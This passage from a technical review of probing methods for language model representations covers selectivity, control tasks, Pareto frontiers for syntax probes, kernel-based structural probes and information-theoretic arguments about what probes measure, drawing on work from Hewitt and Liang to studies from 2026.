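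A frontier uses both probes. Hewitt and Liang did not measure label-shuffled accuracy, but control-task accuracy can replace it on the horizontal axis. The linear probe on ELMo's first layer then dominates both probes on the untrained network, because it is more accurate than either and memorises less. This is clearer evidence than accuracy alone that training helped.

Whether one of ELMo's two layers dominates the other depends on which probes we include. With only the four probes in the table, neither does, because the most accurate probe is on the first layer and the one that memorises least is on the second. If we add Hewitt and Liang's rank-10 linear probe on the first layer, that layer dominates. This probe scores 97.0% on the real task and 64.0% on the control task, so it is more accurate and memorises less than the unrestricted linear probe on the second layer (96.6% and 65.2%). A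 rank-10 probe on the second layer might reverse this, but Hewitt and Liang compared the layers only at their default settings, so the second layer's higher selectivity may be specific to those settings.

### Inflection and lemmas in newer models

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, ran a similar comparison on 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to versions of Pythia, OLMo 2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The largest model has about 8 billion parameters and the newest models date from 2024, so the results may not carry over to the leading models of 2026. The paper appeared at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2026.

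The experiments covered two tasks in six languages (English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish). The first task is to predict a word's lemma, or base form, which for *walked* is *walk*. The second is to predict its inflection, which for *walked* is past tense. The English inflection labels also indicate the part of speech, because nouns are labeled singular or plural and adjectives are labeled positive, comparative or superlative.

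At each layer, Li and Subramani trained a linear probe and a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 64 units. The linear probe is a regression with a small penalty on large weights, so a formula gives its exact solution. For a word split into several pieces, they used the vector of the last piece. They also trained both probes on a control task. The table shows the linear probe's results for English by network depth, in per cent.

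| Model | Task | Measure | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Inflection | Accuracy | 93.4 | 97.1 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.1 |
| | | Selectivity | 34.8 | 48.6 | 55.6 | 59.6 | 60.9 |
| | Lemma | Accuracy | 85.8 | 77.3 | 66.5 | 56.4 | 50.7 |
| | | Selectivity | 9.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Inflection | Accuracy | 91.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 | 95.8 |
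| | | Selectivity | 5.9 | 38.3 | 53.8 | 53.3 | 52.3 |
| | Lemma | Accuracy | 91.6 | 95.2 | 76.9 | 80.8 | 78.1 |
| | | Selectivity | −0.6 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 9.9 |

Inflection is as easy to decode from these models as part of speech was from BERT in 2020. The linear probe already scores between 89.7% and 94.2% in English at layer 0, depending on the model, and the best later layer in the table adds only 3 to 7 points. Some of this gain may not come from context, because many of the newer models split over a third of English words into pieces. The last piece at layer 0 often lacks part of the word, and later layers can combine the pieces.

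Selectivity rises with depth in BERT-Base mainly because word identity becomes harder to read. Between the first and last layers, accuracy on inflection increases by only 1.7 points, while accuracy on the control task drops from 58.6% to 34.2%. As with ELMo, the best layer depends on the measure, with accuracy highest in the middle of the network and selectivity highest at the end.

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* found much less disagreement between accuracy and selectivity in two Pythia models over training. Control accuracy hardly changed, so the selectivity curve for part of speech was almost the accuracy curve shifted down. Selectivity adds information to a comparison only when the representations differ in how easily a probe can read word identity from them.

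#### Low selectivity on lemmas

On lemmas, selectivity is close to zero in many of the models and languages. We should expect this because a word's form nearly always determines its lemma. The lemma task, like the control task, therefore requires a probe to identify the form and memorise the right answer. Li and Subramani instead take the low selectivity to mean that the high accuracy in early layers comes mostly from surface correlations.

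The two tasks differ mainly in that *walk* and *walked* share a label in the lemma task but get independent random labels in the control task. Selectivity should therefore be higher in languages where each lemma has more forms. The next table compares the number of forms per lemma in Li and Subramani's data with the linear probe's selectivity halfway through Qwen2.5-7B.

| Language | Word forms per lemma | Selectivity on lemmas |
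|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| German | 1.32 | 10.4 |
| English | 1.49 | 12.1 |
| French | 1.77 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 2.86 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3.09 | 0.3 |

Five of the six languages follow the expected order. In Chinese, almost every lemma has a single form, so the real and random labels are equally arbitrary for the probe, and selectivity is zero even though accuracy is 84.4%. This explanation does not cover the exception, Turkish, which has by far the smallest data set, with about 21,000 words.

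Selectivity can also fall below zero when the real task is difficult, as in Hewitt and Liang's parsing experiment. In the two Pythia models, selectivity was negative throughout training for the length of a dependency arc and for a word's depth in the tree. Both depend more on the sentence than on the word, so the random labels were easier for probes to learn.

### Does a negative gap mean spurious correlation?

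Li and Subramani define the linear separability gap as the perceptron's selectivity minus the linear probe's. They find the gap mostly negative for both lemmas and inflection, and conclude that the perceptron's extra capacity captures spurious correlations instead of linguistic structure.

Write $R$ for accuracy on the real task and $C$ for accuracy on the control task. The gap is then

$$(R_{\text{MLP}} - C_{\text{MLP}}) - (R_{\text{lin}} - C_{\text{lin}}) = (R_{\text{MLP}} - R_{\text{lin}}) - (C_{\text{MLP}} - C_{\text{lin}})$$

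The right-hand side is the perceptron's gain on the real task minus its gain on the control task. The table gives both gains, in percentage points, for several results halfway through the network. Control accuracy here is real accuracy minus selectivity.

| Model and language | Task | Real task: linear → perceptron | Control task: linear → perceptron | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base, English | Inflection | 97.7 → 98.3 | 42.1 → 56.7 | −14.0 |
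| BERT-Base, English | Lemma | 66.5 → 80.8 | 53.1 → 73.9 | −6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | Inflection | 96.6 → 96.3 | 42.8 → 50.7 | −8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, English | Lemma | 76.9 → 83.1 | 64.8 → 76.1 | −5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Turkish | Lemma | 87.8 → 63.9 | 87.5 → 51.1 | +12.5 |

For inflection in BERT-Base, the linear probe leaves only 2.3 points of accuracy to gain. Any perceptron that gains more than that on the control task will produce a negative gap, whatever it has learned about inflection. The perceptron tested here was slightly more accurate than the linear probe on held-out text. It could also memorise more labels, but we can't tell from that whether it relied on memorised labels in the real task.

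The conclusion is even less convincing for lemmas. In BERT-Base, the perceptron was 14.3 points more accurate than the linear probe. Li and Subramani suggest that some of the perceptron's advantage reflects memorisation. But a lemma probe has to recognise words, and the perceptron can evidently do this in middle layers where a linear probe often fails. The negative gap hides this finding about how BERT encodes word identity.

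A positive gap can also be misleading, as in Turkish. Li and Subramani describe the positive gaps there as cases where a perceptron can extract additional selective signal. But in the example above, the perceptron scored 23.9 points below the linear probe on the real task, and the gap is positive only because the perceptron scored 36.4 points below it on the control task. A hidden layer of 64 units may be too narrow to tell thousands of lemmas apart, especially with so little training data.

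In all five rows, accuracy changed less on the real task than on the control task, so the sign of the gap shows only which probe memorised more. Plotting the two probes as points on a frontier is more informative. For inflection in BERT-Base, the line between them is almost flat, because the perceptron gains 0.6 points of accuracy with 14.6 points more memorisation. Without any assumption about spurious correlations, this supports Li and Subramani's main claim about inflection, that a linear probe can recover nearly all of what a perceptron can.

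A direct test for spurious correlations would compare the probes on word forms missing from the training text. If the perceptron's advantage came from memorising individual forms, it should disappear there. A second test would use forms with more than one function, such as English *walk*, which can be an infinitive or a present-tense verb. Memorising such a form is not enough to determine its label. Li and Subramani list these forms among the cases they did not examine.

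## Rising frontiers in dependency parsing

Pimentel and colleagues found rising frontiers in full dependency parsing. Probes that could memorise more also parsed better, and BERT clearly outperformed fastText in three of the five languages.

### The biaffine probe

The probe is a reduced version of the biaffine parser, which Timothy Dozat and Christopher Manning introduced in 2017 and which *Scaling Graph-Based Dependency Parsing with Arc Vectorization and Attention-Based Refinement* (2025) still treats as the standard design. It finds the head of each word in three steps:

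1. Two multilayer perceptrons process every word's vector $h_i$. One turns it into a vector $a_i$ for the word's role as a possible head, and the other into a vector $b_i$ for its role as a dependent.
2. A matrix $W$ gives each pair of words a score, $s_{ij} = a_i^\top W\, b_j$, for word $i$ as the head of word $j$.
3. For each word $j$, a softmax turns the scores of all possible heads into probabilities:

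$$p(\text{head of } j \text{ is } i) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{kj}}}$$

If the possible heads of *old* in "the old dog slept" have scores of 3 for *dog*, 1 for *slept*, and 0 for both *the* and the root position, the probe gives *dog* a probability of 81%.

The original parser also has a recurrent network, which passes information between the words of the sentence before the perceptrons process them. Pimentel and colleagues removed it, so context can reach the probe only through the vectors, as in the labelling tasks.

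Non-contextual vectors are at a severe disadvantage in dependency probing. In "the dog chased the cat", both tokens of *the* have the same fastText vector, so every candidate head gets the same score for both. The probe therefore attaches both to the same word, and at least one attachment is wrong. BERT's vectors for the two tokens differ, partly because they encode position.

Pimentel and colleagues measured accuracy as the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words for which the probe picks the right head, regardless of the relation's label. They measured complexity by how well the probe fitted heads permuted within each sentence.

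Permuting the heads in a sentence preserves how many dependents each word has. The true heads in "the old dog slept" are *dog*, *dog*, *slept* and the root. In any order, *dog* is the answer for two of the four words, so a probe that always picks *dog* scores 50% without memorising anything. It only needs the grammatical information of which word has the most dependents. If this is easier to recognise from BERT's vectors than from fastText's, BERT's probes will look more complex than their memorisation justifies, and the frontier will understate BERT's lead.

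### The areas under the parsing frontiers

The table gives the area under each frontier, with shuffled-head accuracy as the complexity measure.

| Language | BERT | fastText | Random | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

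ALBERT also scored 0.57 in English, and RoBERTa scored 0.54. On the same complexity measure, BERT's lead over fastText in English is 0.17 for parsing, 0.11 for arc labelling and 0.04 for part-of-speech labelling. In Finnish, the leads are 0.13, 0.02 and zero. The lead varies much less between tasks in Turkish, where it is 0.04 for parsing and 0.03 for arc labelling.

Random vectors only identify the word, so fastText's lead over them shows how much the information it encodes about spelling and usage helps. This lead is just 0.01 in English but 0.10 in Finnish, probably because of the Finnish case endings.

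Marathi is the exception, with fastText at 0.27 and BERT at 0.25. Its treebank is so small that even a modest probe can memorise much of the training set, especially from BERT's vectors. With only 412 test tokens, the 0.02 difference in area could also easily be due to chance.

Linear probes nearly matched multilayer perceptrons on the labelling tasks, but not on parsing. When Pimentel and colleagues used the nuclear norm to measure complexity, one-hot vectors again gave the best results with the simplest probes.

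### Why a curve might rise

One explanation is that the language model's vectors encode the dependency tree in a non-linear form, so a probe needs hidden layers to extract it.

A probe may also be accurate because it works out the tree from simpler features. Suppose the only syntactic information in BERT's vectors is each word's part of speech and position. A large enough probe could learn from the treebank that an English determiner usually attaches to the nearest noun on its right. It would then usually find the correct head of *the*, even though BERT had never represented the link.

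Alternatively, parsing may need a larger probe regardless of what the vectors contain. Without hidden layers, the parsing probe on BERT computes a bilinear score with 589,824 weights, about 45 times as many as a linear part-of-speech probe.

It can be hard to distinguish a network that encodes a property non-linearly from a probe that computes the property from simpler features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) discusses an experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes identified whether a piece was black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but reached 99% when the labels were "mine" and "yours". A piece's colour follows from whose piece it is and whose turn it is, but no weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour. A probe with a hidden layer could combine them, and we could describe the result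 either as non-linear encoding by the network or as computation by the probe. A dependency frontier could likewise rise because the treebank and the model organise the same information differently.

#### What baselines can rule out

Plotting baselines on the same axes helps separate these explanations. If the curve for random vectors rises as steeply as BERT's, the rise is weak evidence about BERT, because larger probes are better at the task even when the vectors only identify words. If BERT's curve rises and the baseline's stays flat, the larger probes are extracting something that only BERT's vectors provide. This does not rule out that parsing needs a large probe, because a probe on random vectors may exhaust their useful information before it uses its full capacity.

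A stricter baseline would give the probe vectors that list each word's identity, part of speech and position. If its curve matched BERT's, the probe could be building the trees from those features, and the rise would not be evidence that BERT encodes the trees. *Pareto Probing* does not include this baseline. It also does not test a BERT with random weights, which would show how much of the gap comes from access to word order without any learned knowledge of language. The English gap of 0.17 is therefore good evidence that BERT's vectors contain usable information beyond word identity, but weaker evidence that they encode trees.

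The gap between two curves is still better evidence than the slope of one. Suppose BERT's accuracy rises from 50% to 75% between two levels of probe complexity, while fastText's rises from 40% to 50%. BERT's 25-point rise alone doesn't identify its cause. But fastText gains 10 points without contextual vectors, and the gap between the two widens from 10 points to 25. Both curves use the same treebank and the same family of probes, so the difference must come from the vectors or from how the complexity measure treats them.

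*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) compares the tree its syntax probe predicts for each sentence with both the true parse and a chain that links each word to its neighbours. The predicted trees are eventually closer to the true parse than to the chain for models trained on speech, but closer to the chain for a model trained on non-speech sounds. The score against the true parse alone would not show this reversal, because true parses and chains share many links.

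### A non-linear structural probe

White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, tested whether BERT encodes syntax non-linearly. They started from the structural probe that Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019. It learns a matrix $B$ such that the distance between two words' transformed vectors, $\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$, approximates the number of steps between the words in the dependency tree. An algorithm then joins the words into the tree with the smallest total distance. The usual score is the undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS), the share of true links that appear in the predicted tree.

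White and colleagues wanted a non-linear probe with no more parameters than the linear one, so that any improvement would not come from a larger network. They replaced the distance with one based on a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two vectors. Their most successful kernel was the radial basis function (RBF), which gives

$$d(i,j)^2 = 2 - 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

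The table shows UUAS for multilingual BERT in per cent.

| Language | Linear | Polynomial kernel | RBF kernel | Gain from RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 58.39 | 50.10 | 60.99 | 2.60 |
| English | 57.96 | 59.67 | 62.77 | 4.81 |
| Finnish | 59.90 | 57.12 | 63.08 | 3.18 |
| Korean | 68.63 | 67.58 | 71.87 | 3.24 |
| Tamil | 48.52 | 54.43 | 56.96 | 8.44 |
| Turkish | 58.87 | 55.29 | 61.67 | 2.80 |

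The RBF gains are statistically significant in all six languages. White and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at least part of its syntactic knowledge non-linearly, and they point out that the RBF kernel resembles BERT's attention mechanism. If they are right, a frontier that contains only linear probes plateaus too low and underestimates how much syntax the vectors contain.

The formula does not support this conclusion. The RBF distance increases whenever $\|Bh_i - Bh_j\|$ increases, so it ranks word pairs in the same order as the linear distance. The tree-building algorithm depends only on this order, so the two probes produce the same tree for any given $B$. A linear probe that used the matrix from the RBF training would also score 62.77% in English.

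The gain must therefore come from training, which found a better matrix. White and colleagues credit the kernel combined with regularisation, so the penalty on $B$ may account for some of the gain. They also note that the RBF distance has an upper limit, which makes training concentrate on words that are close together in the tree. These pairs determine which links appear, so this should help UUAS. It should help less with ordering all the distances in a sentence, and the RBF probe did worse than the linear one on that measure in English, Finnish and Korean.

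The training loss can also make a linear-only frontier too low. Two linear probes with the same rank and number of weights can differ by several points if they are trained with different loss functions. Researchers should try more than one loss before they attribute a low plateau to the vectors or to linearity.

The polynomial kernel is a better test of non-linearity because it can change the order of the distances. It did better than the linear probe in English and Tamil and worse in the other four languages. A sigmoid kernel did worse than the linear probe in all six.

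Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, found the description of the kernel probes too unclear to reproduce, so they built their own version, which applies a non-linear function to each transformed vector before measuring the distance. On the last layer, their RBF probe scored 69.71% on BERT and 60.77% on the larger version of BERT, compared with 66.65% and 60.10% for a linear probe. They give no error bars. As written, their formula reduces each word to a single number, which would turn every predicted tree into a chain, so their code probably differs from the formula. The evidence for non-linear encoding is thin in both papers.

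Pal and Pawar also varied the rank of $B$ from 1 to 256 and found that UUAS stopped improving beyond 64 or 128. So even among linear probes, accuracy on syntax trees keeps rising well past rank 16, which is enough for part of speech.

### Syntax probes on newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared linear and non-linear probes for dependency trees in current language models, so whether the frontier still rises for parsing is an open question. Li and Subramani compared the two for inflection in 25 models and found a nearly flat frontier. Recent work on syntax trees mostly uses linear probes of a fixed size. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026), for example, keeps the rank of 64 from Hewitt and Manning's protocol.

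These studies show where linear probes fail. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on BERT-large and two models from 2023, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes were far more accurate than a baseline that uses only the distance between words in the sentence. But accuracy on the link between a verb and its subject fell by about 40 points when adverbs separated them by a distance of only three words. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to *cabinet* as well as to *keys*.

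Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why the probe recovers long links less accurately: most links in the training data join neighbouring words, the models may encode syntax non-linearly, or the models may not represent long links accurately. A separate frontier for long links would help to distinguish these explanations. If larger probes trained on the same sentences recovered the links, that would show that the vectors contain enough information to find them. The loss function also matters, since a second linear probe, which also learned the direction and name of each link, lost accuracy more slowly as the distance grew.

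In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) scored each of 42 grammatical relations separately with rank-64 probes on five models, including GPT-J and ModernBERT. Three properties of a relation explained 74% of the variation in its score on BERT: the average distance between the two words, the spread of those distances, and how varied the heads are in meaning and use. Relations with long links or varied heads scored lower.

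Vigneaux and colleagues treat the effect of varied heads as a measure of how far language models fall short of abstract syntax. But they use only one probe size, so they cannot tell whether the model or the probe is the limit. A linear map of rank 64 may have trouble covering many different kinds of head. Plotting a frontier for each relation would help separate these explanations. If larger probes closed the gap between relations with varied heads and those with uniform heads, the cause would be how the model stores the information or how much the probe can learn, rather than missing information.

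Some evidence suggests that adding dimensions to a linear probe helps little. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained linear syntax probes on 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, some probes with 256 dimensions and others with as many as the model's own vectors. Scores from the two sizes correlated well across models, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the additional dimensions are unnecessary. However, they base this on how well each probe's scores predict the models' grammatical judgements, not on a direct comparison of parsing accuracy.

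### Are harder tasks better probes?

Pimentel and colleagues take the wider gap between BERT and fastText in parsing as support for their call for harder tasks.

One objection is that a harder task leaves more for the probe to learn. Pimentel and colleagues warn earlier in the paper that an overly complex probe may have "learned the task". Parsing makes this problem worse because the most accurate probes now also have the most capacity. A frontier shows how much capacity a probe needs to reach each level of accuracy, but not how the probe uses that capacity.

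Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "hard", and parsing is hard in both senses. A task can be hard because the answer depends on the rest of the sentence, which makes it useful for comparing BERT with fastText. It can also be hard because working out the answer takes a lot of computation, even when the vectors contain all the relevant facts. This makes the result harder to interpret, because the probe may be doing that computation itself.

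*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of 147 probing studies, estimates how reported accuracy varies with the phenomenon under study. Accuracy was 0.12 higher for part of speech and other lexical properties and 0.04 lower for dependency parsing, though the difference for dependency parsing was not statistically significant. Researchers choose different probes for different tasks, so these figures reflect the probes as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

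A task can show a large gap between BERT and fastText without being a good test of syntax. Predicting the previous word in the sentence would produce a very large gap, since fastText vectors contain no information about neighbouring words, but success would show no knowledge of grammar. Zhang and Bowman's untrained network was better than the trained ones at this kind of task. Parsing would be a much more convincing test of syntax if BERT also had a large lead over a network with the same architecture and random weights.

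Researchers can also exclude the easiest links from the score. A rule that attaches each word to a neighbour gets many links right, and a probe can learn such a rule from position alone. A separate frontier for the links that the rule gets wrong would cover cases such as *keys* and *are*, where the probe needs more than word order.

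## The case for the most accurate probe, whatever its complexity

Earlier in 2020, before they proposed frontiers, Pimentel and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always choose the best-performing probe they can train, however complex it is. This position leaves little use for frontiers. It depends on what they think a probe should measure.

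### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a label, measured in bits. Someone who knows only how often each tag occurs in the English treebank has 3.61 bits of uncertainty about the tag of a random word. Sixteen equally common tags would give 4 bits. Let $T$ be the tag and $R$ the word's vector. The mutual information between them is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from knowing the vector:

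$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

Pimentel and colleagues propose that probing estimates this quantity. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, because it depends on the true probability $p(t \mid r)$ of each tag given each vector. A probe supplies approximate probabilities $q(t \mid r)$ instead. Its cross-entropy, the loss that researchers usually minimise in training, is

$$\begin{aligned}
H_q(T \mid R) &= \mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(t \mid r)\right] \\
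&= \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(t \mid r)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(t \mid r)}{q(t \mid r)}\right] \\
&= H(T \mid R) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; H(T \mid R)
\end{aligned}$$

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Therefore

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the vector and the tag, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Restricting the probe can only make the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues call Hewitt and Liang's choice between revealing structure and learning the task a false dichotomy, because we measure what the vector reveals about the tag by learning to predict the tag from the vector.

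The bound applies to cross-entropy on held-out text, since a probe that memorises its training labels can push its training loss below $H(T \mid R)$. It also ranks probes by cross-entropy, which can give a different order from ranking them by accuracy. A probe that always gives the correct tag a probability of 51% is 100% accurate, but its cross-entropy is 0.97 bits, more than four times that of the best English probe on BERT.

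### How much BERT adds to word identity

To put BERT's figure in context, Pimentel and colleagues compare it with what remains after applying a control function $c$. Their control functions identify the word from its BERT vector and return a non-contextual vector for that word, such as its fastText vector. In practice, they train a second probe on the fastText vectors. The gain is the information lost in the replacement:

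$$G = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

The true gain cannot be negative, because $c(R)$ is a function of $R$ and, by the data-processing inequality, a function of a variable never contains more information about a label than the variable itself. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz later found control functions and control tasks to be almost equivalent as criteria, in theory and in experiments.

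The table gives the results for part of speech in bits. The gains come from unrounded figures.

| Language | Training words | Tag entropy | Left given BERT | Left given fastText | Left given random vectors | Estimated gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 203,762 | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 3.17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 1.43 | 0.14 |
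| Basque | 72,869 | 3.17 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.83 | −0.06 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 3.17 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.81 | −0.13 |

In English, the probe on BERT removed 3.38 of the 3.61 bits of entropy, or 94%, and the probe on fastText removed 89%. BERT's gain over fastText was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages studied. For dependency-arc labels, it did better in all eleven, with the largest gain in English (0.55 bits, or 12% of their entropy).

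The Basque gain of −0.06 is impossible as a true value, so it must come from estimation error. Each cross-entropy exceeds the true conditional entropy by the probe's KL divergence, which gives

$$\text{estimated gain} = G - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{BERT}} + \mathrm{KL}_{\text{fastText}}$$

Since $G$ is at least zero, the BERT probe must be at least 0.06 bits further from the best possible predictor than the fastText probe. The Basque test set has 24,335 words, so noise in the test scores is probably too small to explain this difference. Pimentel and colleagues attribute it to the limited training data. A word's BERT vector changes with every context, and a probe has to learn from about 73,000 words which of those changes matter for the tag.

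Positive gains have the same problem. The English estimate is the difference between two lower bounds, which is not itself a bound in either direction. The true remaining uncertainty could be anywhere from 0 to 0.23 bits given BERT and from 0 to 0.39 bits given fastText, so these figures are compatible with any true gain from 0 to 0.39 bits.

Random vectors show how large the estimation errors can be. If no two words share a vector, a fixed random vector identifies its word just as a fastText vector does, so the two contain the same information about the tag. Yet the English probes left 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the tag with random vectors and 0.39 with fastText. The whole 0.33-bit difference is estimation error, and it is twice the gain attributed to BERT.

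### What a perfect probe would measure

The second result in the paper concerns probes without any estimation error. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, or for two positions in one sentence. The sentence $S$ can then in principle be recovered from its vectors, and applying the data-processing inequality twice gives

$$I(T;S) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \ge I(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))) = I(T;S)$$

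The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. BERT's vectors therefore contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the plain text does. The proof doesn't require BERT to be trained, so it also applies to a network with random weights if each input gets its own vector. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a code that assigns each sentence its own integer.

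With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would be $I(T;S \mid W)$, the information that the sentence $S$ adds about a word's tag $T$ once the word $W$ is known. This quantity is a property of the language, such as English or Basque. Pimentel and colleagues accept that we therefore cannot learn anything about the representations from perfect probes.

### Are contextual vectors unique?

Pimentel and colleagues defend the assumption that no two sentences share a vector. They argue that a coincidence is infinitely unlikely because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors. There are enough vectors for every sentence to have its own, but a particular network could still map two sentences to the same one.

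In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that decoder-only transformers, the design used in GPT-2 and Llama, give different prompts different final vectors with probability one. For any two different prompts, the distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different vectors. Random initialisation therefore has probability zero of producing a collision, and they show that a finite number of gradient steps does not change this.

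They also compared the final vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in six models and found no collisions. Their inversion algorithm recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2's vectors without error. It works through the prompt token by token, running GPT-2 on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector. The vectors contain all the information needed to recover the text, but this method requires the whole language model.

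The proof does not cover BERT, which reads text in both directions. For decoder-only models, it establishes less than Pimentel and colleagues assume. These models read from left to right, so a word's vector depends only on that word and the text before it. The vector for *love* at the start of "love is blind" is the same in every sentence that begins with *love*. It identifies the text so far but not the whole sentence, so even a perfect probe would have to guess the tag without any information from *is*. BERT's vectors could therefore contain more information about a word's tag than those of a much larger left-to-right model.

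The proof also treats weights and vectors as exact real numbers. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, looked for collisions in Llama 3 and Qwen models and found none at full precision or with internal vectors rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits produced a small number of collisions, mostly in deeper layers. So uniqueness is a good approximation for the models that people usually probe. But distinct vectors can still be very close. The smallest distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001, and a probe trained on a treebank is unlikely to learn to use differences that small.

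### Where frontiers have to meet

If two representations both preserve the whole sentence, probes with unlimited capacity and training data must reach the same accuracy on both, so their frontiers can differ only where capacity or data is limited. This applies to BERT and to the same network with random weights, if that network gives different sentences different vectors. Non-contextual vectors that identify the word also converge to the same accuracy as each other, but a lower one, because they omit the rest of the sentence.

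Hewitt and Liang's ELMo results already show some of this convergence, since their larger probe was almost as accurate on the untrained network as on ELMo's first layer.

On real frontiers, the plateaus usually differ in height because treebanks are finite. A higher plateau means that large probes learned the task better from the labelled words available, and the gap might shrink with a larger treebank. A lower plateau is not evidence that the representation lacks the information. Comparisons of plateau height should therefore state the number of training words.

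### Usable information

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntax easier to extract, and they urge researchers to define ease of extraction more rigorously. In a footnote, they cite *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) as one possible attempt at such a definition.

Xu and colleagues begin with encrypted messages. In the standard theory, which Claude Shannon founded, an intercepted message is highly informative about the sender's plans even if nobody can read it, because unlimited computation would break the code. They instead define information relative to a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of functions that the reader is able to use. Each function turns an input into probabilities for the labels, and the family must include the option of ignoring the input. The uncertainty left after seeing $X$ is the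 lowest cross-entropy that any member of the family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity when the functions receive no input. The usable information, written $I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y)$, is the amount by which seeing $X$ lowers the uncertainty:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

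If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For any smaller family, processing the input can increase the usable information. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and the label $y$ is 1 when they differ. The best a linear probe can do is give each label a probability of 50%, so the usable information is zero. If a network adds a third entry, the product $x_1x_2$, a linear probe can predict the label perfectly because $y = x_1 + x_2 - 2x_1x_2$, and the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit with or without the third entry.

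*Data Checklist* (2024) explains that processing can make existing information more usable without adding new information. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which concerns readers with unlimited computing power. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly non-linear encoding can have high total information but little that is usable.

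On this account, a researcher must name a family of probes before asking how much information a vector contains. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information "observer-relative" for this reason. The limit on the probe's capacity is part of what the researcher wants to know, so it doesn't spoil the measurement, as it does for Pimentel and colleagues.

Subtracting the English probe's cross-entropy from the tag entropy gives 3.38 bits. This is both a lower bound on the mutual information and an estimate of how much information multilayer perceptrons of the sizes the researchers tried can use.

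A frontier extends the idea to many families of probes. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging a family never increases the remaining uncertainty, because the larger family still contains every function in the smaller one. Linear probes of rank at most 6 include all those of rank at most 5, so cross-entropy should never rise as the rank limit increases. If it does, the cause is training or noise. Probes ordered by label-shuffled accuracy are not nested in this way, so a frontier that uses it to measure complexity only loosely shows usable information.

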